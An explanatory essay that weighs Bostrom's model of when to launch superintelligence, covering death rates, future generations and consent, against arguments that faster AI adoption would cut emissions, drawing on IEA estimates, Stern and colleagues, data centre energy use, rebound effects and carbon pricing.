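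In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk from launching it falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% from then on. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, just long enough to cover the first two periods. The best pause is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 5.7 years if it is 99%.

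If people could also bring AGI forward, the best plan in the 50% case would be to build it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be developed quickly but deployed slowly, because care does the most good just before launch. However, skipping five years of earlier safety research would leave the risk at launch at about 26% instead of 20%.

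Bostrom also considers what happens when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Decision-makers start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing the test equals the system's chance of causing extinction, so a system with a 30% risk would fail 30% of the time. Such a test can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years because good results allow an earlier launch. Bostrom concludes that responding to evidence is better than fixing a launch date in advance, provided that whoever is in charge will delay the launch after a bad result.

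### Who gains from hurrying

A healthy 20-year-old can wait thirty years for a safer launch of superintelligence, but a 90-year-old would probably die first. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain from a risky launch. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

One objection is that the old have already had their share of life and the young should come first. Bostrom considers a version of this view on which living much beyond seventy adds little to a person's good fortune, and he accepts that it would justify considerably longer delays. He rejects it, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation might remove. Even now, very old people usually want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or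 over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives on people's preferred launch dates roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers.

### The death rate in the formula, and why climate change hardly enters

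An average of 40 remaining years corresponds in the model to a death rate of 2.5% a year. For eight billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million who actually die. This is because everyone in the model has the same chance of dying each year, while most real people are young enough that their risk will stay low for several decades. The model therefore greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

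With a death rate of 0.8%, which is close to the real one, the wait in the simplest 20% case grows from eight months to about eleven years. The correction is smaller for much longer delays, since the people now alive would be getting older. The plan to build AGI five years early also looks worse. It would spare about 310 million people from dying before the launch, but the extra six percentage points of extinction risk would cause about 470 million deaths on average. The number of deaths alone therefore can't support Bostrom's result, though it might still hold because he also discounts the future and assumes that life would improve.

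Climate change barely affects any of these figures. Bostrom observes that most people now die of age-related and other medical conditions, so AI systems short of AGI would probably not change the average death rate much unless they changed medicine. If climate change killed an extra million people a year (an invented number), it would add less than 2% to present deaths and, in the simplest model, shorten the 9.4-year wait by about two weeks.

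The view that only existing people matter also leaves out many victims of climate change, because carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet when people not yet born are old. Anyone who counts those victims is counting future generations, and so must also count the loss of every future generation in an AI disaster.

### Whether the promised years are real

Readers who discussed the paper online objected that its results depend mostly on the assumption of extreme life extension. His own formula confirms this. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the wait would be almost eleven years rather than eight months in the 20% case, and about twenty years rather than nine in the 50% case. Some also called the figure of 1,400 arbitrary, but the exact number matters much less. Even an unlimited lifespan would shorten the nine-year wait by only about three months,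 because once the gain in lifespan is very large, living long enough to receive it matters more than its size.

The same readers asked why people would need superintelligence to live longer, since ordinary medical research might slow ageing, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems. Bostrom does consider a breakthrough that lowers the death rate before launch to the level he hopes superintelligence would bring. If AGI were available now with a 50% risk, he calculates, this would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. But he never estimates how likely the breakthrough is, so in most of his tables he in effect treats superintelligence as the only way to live much longer.

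Others suggested cryonics, preserving a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. If it works, someone who dies during a pause could still benefit from a later cure. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify waiting longer for AI. He thought existing preservation methods might already be good enough, but pointed out that hardly anyone uses them and that longevity research has moved slowly. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which would be another reason for any pause to come late.

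The model also allows only two outcomes: everybody dies or everybody gets a long life. Several readers feared something worse than death, for example that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others doubted that the treatments would reach the whole world. Adding either possibility to the model would lower the value of a launch that doesn't kill anyone, and so lengthen the best delay.

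### Whether future people count

The most basic dispute is about the person-affecting view. In the note that opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to examine the impersonal view too, but set it aside for length and might never return to it. A similar model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites, gives a rough idea of what that view implies. On the impersonal view, the harm in waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the deaths of individuals, since others are born to replace them. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the future is very long, a 50% AI risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about 38 years, until the risk is below 1%. The person-affecting model justified waiting nine years, until the risk was 19%.

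People can want a longer wait without fully accepting the impersonal view. One reader modelled a modest concern for posterity by supposing that people would sacrifice 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a purely self-interested population should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. A population willing to make the 10% sacrifice should wait about 22 years, when the risk is 16%.

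In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper as accelerationist, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He was shocked that Bostrom, who did so much to draw attention to human extinction, had published a calculation that gives no weight to future generations. Häggström considers the paper's statement that it adopts only one perspective a "deniability clause". He expects readers to conclude that haste is good, while Bostrom can answer any criticism by saying that he was merely following an assumption to its conclusion. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

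Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In the online discussion, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a reasonable moral outlook and thinks studying the parts separately is useful, as his earlier papers did with the impersonal view.

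That is a fair defence of the method, but Häggström has some grounds to complain about the paper's wording. Bostrom writes in the working paper that it "becomes clear" that people alive today can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version only that this "becomes plausible". He also concludes without qualification that surgery is the right analogy, even though a patient's death in surgery, unlike human extinction, doesn't prevent future generations from existing.

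One reader illustrated this difference with another bargain, in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. In the simplest model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the extra 1,400 years, because the average life expectancy is the same. Most people would find the bargain monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about posterity should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could have children.

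Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and he built the later models because the simple one leaves out so much, including risk aversion and how the benefits are distributed. He also suggested that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. The reader answered that all the later models still involve some risk at launch, so the same comparison applies to a 20% chance of extinction. Bostrom's point about killing explains why the bargain is so repugnant, but it doesn't explain why a risk to all future generations should count for no more than a risk to the living.

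How much people care about posterity is harder to settle. Häggström guesses that an ordinary person would think you were mad if you asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of a thousand years. Bostrom responded to similar criticism online by pointing out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely, and often leave debts to their successors. This is good evidence that people care less about the future than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent to whether humanity has a future at all, which the model requires.

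### Consent

In the model, a single planner decides for everyone by maximising an average. Unlike a heart patient, who can refuse an operation, people who would rather grow old in a world they understand than gamble on living for centuries have no say. Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission he thinks "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset". He admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

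A supporter of haste could answer that a dying patient hasn't consented to a pause either. Either choice would be forced on some people, even if a majority voted for it. But if the world regrets waiting, the survivors can still launch, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. That is a good reason to ask for wider agreement before a launch than before a short delay. It is a weaker reason when the delay has no end date, since people who are old or ill now would die before a later launch.

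## The argument that AI could cut emissions sooner

Climate change barely alters Bostrom's results, but it gives advocates of faster AI adoption a separate argument, because its damage accumulates. The warming from carbon dioxide depends roughly on the total amount people have emitted, and a large part of each tonne stays in the air for centuries. If a coal plant closes a year late, the extra year's emissions keep warming the planet after it closes. Better technology that arrives later can prevent further emissions, but it can't undo past ones unless someone pays to remove the carbon dioxide from the air.

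Suppose AI cuts carbon dioxide emissions by more each year, reaching 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, an estimate discussed below. If the same growth began a year later, each year's cut would be only as large as the previous year's would have been without the delay. The total cut through 2035 would then be 1.4 billion tonnes smaller. That is about two weeks of present emissions from burning fuel, which are about 35 billion tonnes a year.

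More capable AI might cut emissions by far more. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net zero by 2050 depend on technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. (Net zero means that people remove as much greenhouse gas as they add.) If the arrival of advanced AI determined when all of these technologies spread, each year of delay could add about half a year's worth of emissions at the present rate. This is the strongest climate argument for haste, and it depends on the lack of advanced AI being what holds those technologies back.

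### What technology leaders have claimed

At a conference in October 2024, presenters asked Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy needs without giving up on conservation. According to Business Insider, he replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" because people are not organised to do it. He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

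Schmidt has a financial interest in that bet. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points to Schmidt's large stake in companies building AI. Schmidt also founded White Stork, which develops AI-powered drones. According to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*, he was speaking at an event held by a think tank that he funds to promote military use of AI. He could still be right, but if countries miss their goals because they are badly organised, an AI system that invents a better solar panel won't fix that problem.

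Others have made the case more mildly. Brandt and Lesser (2023) wrote in Fortune that policies to enable AI "may prove one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today". Kate Brandt is Google's chief sustainability officer, and Rich Lesser is global chair of the consultancy BCG, which advises companies on using AI. The economist Nicholas Stern (2024) wrote in *Green and intelligent*, a guest post on Google's website, that AI could help give the world a chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C. He published his team's estimate a year later in a journal article of the same name.

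### Running power grids

Grid operators have to match supply to demand constantly, which is harder when much of the supply depends on the weather. If their forecasts are poor, they keep gas plants running in reserve and sometimes tell wind farms to shut down because the grid can't take the power (curtailment). Better forecasts reduce both kinds of waste.

AI already helps run electricity systems in some places. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's latest study of the subject, describes a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards and has reduced curtailment. In eight European countries, software adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings as market conditions change. This lets grid operators cut demand by up to two gigawatts when supply is short, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. In the United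 States, AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers for signs of failure.

Google DeepMind reported that machine learning could raise the economic value of wind energy by 20%, which is different from producing 20% more electricity. Power that a wind farm can promise in advance is worth more than the same amount delivered without notice, because the buyer needs less backup.

Nobody has yet shown how such tools affect a national grid's emissions. Spencer and Singh say most successes so far have been individual cases.

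### Saving energy in buildings, transport and industry

The typical savings here are modest. In the IEA's *AI and climate change*, automatic control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning cuts a building's energy use by around 10%, and better routes and driving habits cut a vehicle's by 5–10%. A better fuel mix improves a cement kiln's energy efficiency by more than 2%. A steelmaking tool in Brazil predicts temperatures inside a blast furnace so operators can use less fuel and material per tonne of iron.

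These savings depend on equipment that already has sensors and controls, and the large global figures assume that the same tools spread almost everywhere. In one IEA projection, reported in Energy Digital's *IEA: AI's Rising Power Demand Sparks Global Energy Debate*, AI-run heating and cooling could save 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The IEA expects data centres' yearly consumption to grow by more than that, 465 terawatt-hours, between 2025 and 2030.

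AI can also use satellite images to find methane leaks from oil and gas operations. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, so finding these leaks could be one of the cheaper ways to limit warming, although a company still has to send someone to repair them.

### Finding new materials

Better batteries, solar cells and catalysts depend on finding materials with the right properties. Chemists used to search by making and testing each candidate or by slowly calculating its properties. An AI model trained on known materials can estimate those properties much faster.

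DeepMind's GNoME system identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number scientists had identified before, according to Stern and colleagues. At an American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard calculation, and one candidate might cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%. Spencer and Singh say the screening took days instead of years.

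Before a promising material can lead to a cheaper battery, chemists have to make it, check that it survives thousands of charges, and find a way to produce it by the tonne. If a new battery took fifteen years to go from first idea to mass production and screening took two of them (invented numbers), instant screening would save only two years. More capable AI could save more time if it also designed and ran the laboratory tests, but factories would still take time to build.

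### Fusion, weather and climate

A fusion reactor would produce power by joining light atoms, as the sun does. Many designs use magnets to hold an extremely hot gas, or plasma, away from the reactor walls. The plasma shifts quickly, and researchers have trained AI controllers to adjust the magnets in experimental machines. Spencer and Singh mention fusion in only one sentence of their account of AI in energy, where they say that AI supports its development. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid, so fusion has not yet cut emissions. It could cut them enormously if it eventually replaced coal and gas, but AI control solves only one of the problems in the way.

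AI is already useful for predicting weather and its effects. Google's FloodHub forecasts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries. IceNet, built by the British Antarctic Survey and the Alan Turing Institute, predicts sea ice more accurately than a leading physics-based model. Tools like these can save lives and property by helping people prepare for a warmer climate, but their effect on emissions is indirect, through better wind forecasts or better policy. In one study, researchers used machine learning to identify which of about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries had cut emissions most.

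### The estimate of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could reduce yearly emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes in 2035, compared with a future in which countries meet their announced climate pledges. The figures combine all greenhouse gases by converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide with a comparable warming effect. They cover three sectors:

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (billion tonnes) | Main contribution from AI | Yearly saving in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
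|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | More usable output from solar and wind farms | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Tastier and cheaper substitutes | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | More shared trips and cheaper electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

Most of the method concerns how quickly people adopt new products. Sales usually follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues rate each product on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, using a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green. They rate each product for 2035 once with help from AI and once without, convert the ratings into positions on the curve, and treat the difference as AI's contribution.

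A small change in a rating can therefore have a large effect if it moves a product onto the steep part of the curve. Without AI, substitutes take 8–14% of the meat and dairy market in 2035. In the more ambitious of two AI scenarios, they take 27–50%, because AI helps find proteins with better taste and texture and brings the price of every substitute down to that of the animal product. These assumed improvements are judgements about what AI might achieve, and the emissions estimate depends on them. Outsiders can't easily check them because the team provides its data only on request.

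The power estimate instead assumes that AI could raise the output of solar and wind farms, relative to their maximum, by up to 20%. Better forecasts can't increase the wind or sunlight available, but they can help reduce curtailment. If the whole gain came from ending curtailment, operators would have to be discarding at least a sixth of the electricity their farms could produce. AI could also help by adjusting the turbines, and curtailment may grow as countries build more wind and solar power, but a 20% gain worldwide looks optimistic.

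Meat and dairy make up more than half of the highest total, which also weakens the argument about accumulated damage. Much of the warming from livestock comes from methane, which breaks down in about a decade. A year's delay in replacing beef would cause some extra warming, but much of it would fade.

### The estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes

The IEA's 2025 estimate is much lower. In its Widespread Adoption Case, existing AI applications spread through industry, transport and buildings and save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. The IEA applies savings that particular tools have achieved to whole sectors, and leaves out any breakthrough that AI might bring about in the next decade. Axios's *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) gives the IEA's overall figure as around 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035.

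In their 2026 study, Spencer and Singh update this in terms of energy. They estimate that known AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, which is slightly more than Indonesia uses today and 3% of the roughly 450 exajoules the world uses. They call this substantial but small in context, and warn that AI can't replace ordinary efficiency policies.

The two estimates differ mostly because the teams counted different things. Cars are the only large item in both. The IEA leaves out food, and its 1.4 billion tonnes covers savings where people use energy, so it omits most of what AI might do to help grids absorb more wind and solar power. Without power and food, the estimate by Stern and colleagues falls to 0.5–0.6 billion tonnes.

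Both teams considered the grid, but they assumed very different amounts of change. The IEA separately calculated that using 1% more renewable energy would save about 120 million tonnes. Stern and colleagues estimated that a 20% gain would save 1.8 billion tonnes, or 90 million for each 1%. The two teams roughly agree on how much an extra unit of wind or solar power would cut emissions, but disagree on how many extra units AI can deliver.

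Both estimates concern AI that already exists. Stern and colleagues say they considered AI "in its current format and applications", although their higher figures depend on proteins and battery materials that current AI has yet to find. Neither team estimates how much AGI or superintelligence would cut emissions. Someone who wants to pause frontier development can accept both estimates, because a pause wouldn't stop anyone from using today's systems. An opponent who wants to quantify the climate harm of a pause would need to estimate how much further the next generation of systems would cut emissions.

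### The electricity that AI uses

AI also produces emissions. The electricity used by data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, caused around 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. In 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres' electricity use would roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that their emissions would reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

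On these figures, the possible savings of 1.4 billion tonnes are four times the emissions. But the emissions are already happening, while most of the savings depend on companies adopting tools they have so far been slow to adopt. If only a quarter of the savings were achieved, they would just offset the emissions. Stern and colleagues allow for much higher data centre emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035. Their own estimate of the savings exceeds even the top of that range, but the IEA's does not.

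Data centres also store files and stream films, so not all of these emissions come from AI. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) cites an IEA estimate that AI accounts for about 15% of data centres' current electricity demand, a figure the agency calls very uncertain. But AI accounts for much of the growth in that demand, and consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Joshi also quotes a guess by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centres over time", and considers it extremely unlikely.

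Advocates of AI reply that the technology is rapidly becoming more efficient. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and a simple text query now uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. But people keep finding uses for AI that need more energy. Generating a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

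The technology companies also signed around 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025 and have backed new nuclear and geothermal plants, which might lower the cost of those technologies for everyone. But they are building gas plants too, because connecting to the grid takes so long. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of gas power on data-centre sites by 2030, around when the first small nuclear reactors are due to start. Gas plants can run for decades, so some of these may keep emitting long after cleaner power is available.

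Joshi's more fundamental objection is that the AI that helps the climate is mostly different from the AI that uses the energy. He quotes David Rolnick, a computer scientist who co-founded the group Climate Change AI, as saying that "we can have the former without the latter". A program that predicts wind speeds is tiny compared with a large chatbot. In scenarios Joshi cites from the engineering company Schneider Electric, generative AI, which produces text and images, uses six to fourteen times as much electricity in 2030 as older kinds of AI.

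Spencer and Singh, analysts at the IEA, largely agree. They write that the specialised models used in science and industry typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than frontier models, but add that ideas pass between the two. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, has also improved predictions of how materials behave, and researchers increasingly use large language models in their daily work. A pause at the frontier might therefore slow some useful specialised tools, though nobody has measured by how much.

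### When savings lead to more consumption

Making something more efficient makes it cheaper to use, so people tend to use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. If AI cuts the fuel a car needs by 10% and the owner responds by driving 4% more, emissions fall by about 6%. A rebound can also exceed the saving. The IEA gives the example of a self-driving car so convenient that passengers give up the bus or train. Even if the car takes the best possible route, it may emit more than a seat on the train would have.

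Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects because they are hard to predict. They note that some could help, for example if energy saved in a factory went to capturing carbon dioxide, and conclude that the true savings are likely to be significantly larger once such effects are included. That follows only if the helpful effects outweigh the harmful ones, which the paper also leaves out.

The largest rebound may come from economic growth. If AI makes workers more productive, people will have more to spend on flights, bigger homes and new goods. The IEA estimates that growth due to AI could raise global energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. The applications that save energy would cut consumption by about 3%, so growth at the upper end of that range would cancel the whole saving, even if AI spread quickly. Emissions need not rise if the additional energy is clean, and the IEA expects energy policy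 and technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

### AI in oil and gas

Oil and gas companies were using AI before the present boom, and Joshi notes that it helps them explore faster and extract more. AI that finds oil more cheaply lowers the cost of producing a barrel, and cheaper oil competes better with electric cars and heat pumps. Even software that only cuts a refinery's energy bill, so that each barrel causes less pollution, means the company can afford to sell more barrels.

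Stern and colleagues deliberately exclude AI's effects on industries like this one, and the omission could be large. Burning fuel emits 35 billion tonnes a year, so a 4% increase in the amount people burn would cancel out the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes. There is no evidence that AI has had an effect of that size, but a fair estimate would have to subtract whatever effect it has.

A general-purpose technology like AI reaches oil and gas drillers and wind-farm operators at about the same time, and the drillers may have better data, more engineers and more money. Adopting AI a year sooner helps the climate only if the uses that cut emissions grow faster than those that add to them.

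### How good the evidence is

Google long claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, and was still using the figure in April 2025, in policy proposals for the European Union. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by BCG, whose consultants had extrapolated it from their "experience with clients". Google also associated one of its mapping tools with six million tonnes of avoided emissions in 2024. According to a footnote, this is the total saved by the rooftop solar panels linked to the tool. Many of the owners would presumably have installed panels without it, so the tool's contribution is smaller and unknown.

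For his 2026 review, Joshi collected 154 statements about AI's climate benefits from eight sources, including Google and Microsoft documents, two chapters of the IEA's 2025 report and the article by Stern and colleagues. Only 26% cited published academic research. Another 29% cited corporate publications, and 36% cited nothing. He found weak references even in the IEA's report, which bases a claim about halving waste of building materials on the website of a company that sells cost estimates. Of the 154 statements, 150 were about what he calls traditional AI and four were about general chatbots. He found no case of a consumer chatbot causing a substantial, verified cut in emissions.

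Environmental organisations commissioned the review and claimed more than its data support. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) calls 74% of the industry's claims "unproven". That figure covers every claim without an academic citation, and part of the sample didn't come from the industry. A company can measure a real saving without publishing it in a journal, and Joshi accepts that many of the examples involve measured cuts. He also gave every claim equal weight, whether it concerned one factory or a whole continent, and classed narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI.

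The review didn't assess the models behind the totals from the IEA and from Stern and colleagues, so it can't support Joshi's conclusion that the case for a net benefit "lacks any credible basis". It does show that companies have been careless with numbers they use to justify building more data centres. In an article for the Italian publication RiEnergia, the IEA's analysts say that both the fear that AI will greatly worsen climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it are overstated.

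### Why the tools spread slowly

The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption of these applications, so even in 2035 their combined effect could be marginal. Energy companies say their biggest obstacle is a lack of digital skills. Their data often sits in old systems that can't exchange it, and concerns about cyberattacks discourage them from sharing it. Fewer than half the world's electricity meters are digitally connected. Regulators in many countries also let utilities earn a fixed return on equipment investments, so a utility can make more money from a new power line than from software that would make the line unnecessary.

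A more capable model released next year would not remove any of these obstacles, although it might help with the shortage of skills. So for at least the next few years, a pause in frontier development would probably add less to emissions than the slow adoption of existing tools is already adding.

Financial incentives matter as much as skills. Stern and his colleagues doubt that markets will steer AI towards cutting emissions without help from governments, a view repeated in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025). Bauer and Wagner, two climate researchers, warn that without the right incentives AI could become another massive source of emissions. Where emitting carbon dioxide costs nothing, a factory owner has no financial reason to install an AI system that cuts emissions unless it also saves enough fuel to pay for itself.

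## Whether AI could help put a price on carbon

Some advocates of advanced AI hope it would help people agree on a carbon price. The strong version of this claim is that externalities such as carbon emissions will stay unpriced until advanced AI arrives, so each year of delay is another year in which polluters pay nothing. Whether that is right depends on what has stopped governments from pricing carbon so far.

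### A remedy from 1920

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing a harmful activity by the amount of damage it does to others. If a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $100 of damage, a tax of $100 makes a company cut every tonne it can cut for less than that and pay the tax on the rest. This works even if the company doesn't care about the climate and the government doesn't know the cheapest way to cut emissions.

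The government does have to estimate the damage. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) argues that Pigou's approach falters when people are uncertain or disagree about the damage. It proposes payments that depend on how far each participant is above or below the average, at a rate tied to results that everyone can observe. But uncertainty about the right price can't explain a price of zero. If estimates of the damage ranged from $50 to $300 a tonne, a $50 tax would be better than none whichever estimate was correct.

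Many governments already price carbon. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), which announces the latest *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing*, counts 87 policies that together put a direct price on just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* reports that India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam have recently introduced new policies.

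All of this happened without advanced AI, so the strong claim is false. It is more plausible that, without it, prices will stay too low and spread too slowly. A price of $21 a tonne adds only about five cents to a litre of petrol. Carbon prices covered 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2010, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, and now cover about 30%. At that pace, they would not cover all emissions until about 2070.

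### Why two countries that would both gain still emit

Suppose two countries can each cut emissions at a cost of $6 billion. Each cut prevents $10 billion of climate damage, half of it at home and half in the other country. These are the results in billions of dollars, compared with neither country cutting:

| | B cuts | B emits |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | A gains 4, B gains 4 | A loses 1, B gains 5 |
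| **A emits** | A gains 5, B loses 1 | No change for either |

Both countries would be better off if both cut emissions. But if B cuts, A gains 5 by emitting and only 4 by cutting. If B emits, A loses 1 by cutting and nothing by emitting. So A does better by emitting, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Economists call this free riding, because each country hopes to benefit from the other's cuts without making its own.

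The problem gets worse with more countries. If ten equal countries shared the $10 billion benefit, each would have to spend $6 billion to save itself $1 billion. The same reasoning suggests why a country might adopt a carbon price but keep it low. If a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage worldwide and a country suffers a tenth of it, a purely selfish government would charge $10 a tonne.

Politics within each country makes matters worse. Much of the damage comes decades after the emissions, when today's ministers will have left office. The losers from a carbon price are also better organised than the winners. Suppose a price costs a coal company $1 billion and benefits 100 million people by $20 each. The country gains $1 billion overall, but the company will hire lobbyists to fight the price, and few people will campaign for it to gain $20.

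Both governments in the example already know every number in the table, so a more intelligent adviser would give them the same advice. Both would cut emissions if emitting carried a penalty of more than $1 billion, if the cost of cutting fell below $5 billion, or if the value each country puts on its own share of the benefit rose above $6 billion. AI could help with any of these changes, though not equally well.

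### Measuring emissions from space

Countries can punish cheating only if they detect it. Because they deal with each other year after year, a country that catches the other cheating can stop cutting its own emissions in response. In the example, a cheat gains an extra $1 billion a year until the other country notices, and then loses $4 billion a year, so faster detection makes cheating less attractive. With nearly 200 countries, the threat to resume emitting is weaker, because carrying it out also harms the countries that kept their word.

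Climate TRACE, a coalition that tracks emissions independently, uses AI to analyse data from more than 300 satellites and 11,000 sensors. But governments had good enough figures for carbon dioxide from fuel long before Climate TRACE existed, because they know roughly how much coal, oil and gas their countries burn. They can collect a carbon tax on these fuels at the mine, port or refinery.

Satellites are much more useful for methane, which can leak from a pipeline for months without anyone reporting it. The United Nations' Methane Alert and Response System uses AI to find large leaks and notifies governments and companies. It has helped stop 41 "super-emitters" in 11 countries since 2023, according to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023*. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) compares the climate benefit to removing a year's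 emissions from almost 24 million petrol cars.

But most alerts bring no response. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reports that the system had sent more than 3,500 by October 2025, and that the response rate had risen from 1% to 12% in a year. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* also gives about 12% for 2025. Only ten countries have reached a response rate of 80%, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds the programme. The rapid rise shows that alerts can prompt action, but people who ignore an alert have been told where the leak is, so they have some reason other than a lack of information for not fixing it.

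Better measurement can even backfire. Polluters buy credits called carbon offsets to compensate for their own emissions. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, describes a case in which measuring forests more accurately generated more offsets, although the forests absorbed no more carbon than before.

AI may help most with carbon charges on imports. The European Union has introduced a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement. Reliable emissions figures for each foreign plant would make such a charge harder to evade, and it could serve as the $1 billion penalty in the two-country example. The European charge didn't depend on advanced AI, though, and the satellites and programs that would improve it are already in use.

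### Bargaining through AI agents

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people can sometimes deal with an externality without a tax. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of harm a day to a neighbour, and a filter costs $60 a day. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can pay it between $60 and $100 a day to fit one. The factory fits the filter in both cases, as long as bargaining costs little. But with thousands of neighbours, the cost of finding everyone, agreeing on terms and enforcing them (the transaction cost) can easily exceed the gain.

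In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier argues that AGI could remove most of this cost. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that negotiates with millions of other agents based on its user's preferences. A delivery lorry's agent would see a fee for entering a street where a child has asthma, and would pay it or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could agree almost instantly on what a factory must pay the residents to increase its emissions. Alex Obadia (2026) makes a similar case in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, and claims that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs.

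*The Coasean Singularity*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, is more cautious, even though it deals mainly with digital markets, where AI agents should find bargaining easiest. The economists expect agents to make searching and contracting easier but also to create new externalities. For example, when AI makes applying for a job almost effortless, employers receive far more applications and may find it harder to pick the right person. The economists leave open the overall effect on welfare.

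They also give an example of an externality that now has a price. AI agents that visit websites impose costs on the owners, and Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, now lets owners charge the agents for each visit. This works because a website can turn away an agent that won't pay, whereas nobody can keep a power station's carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere.

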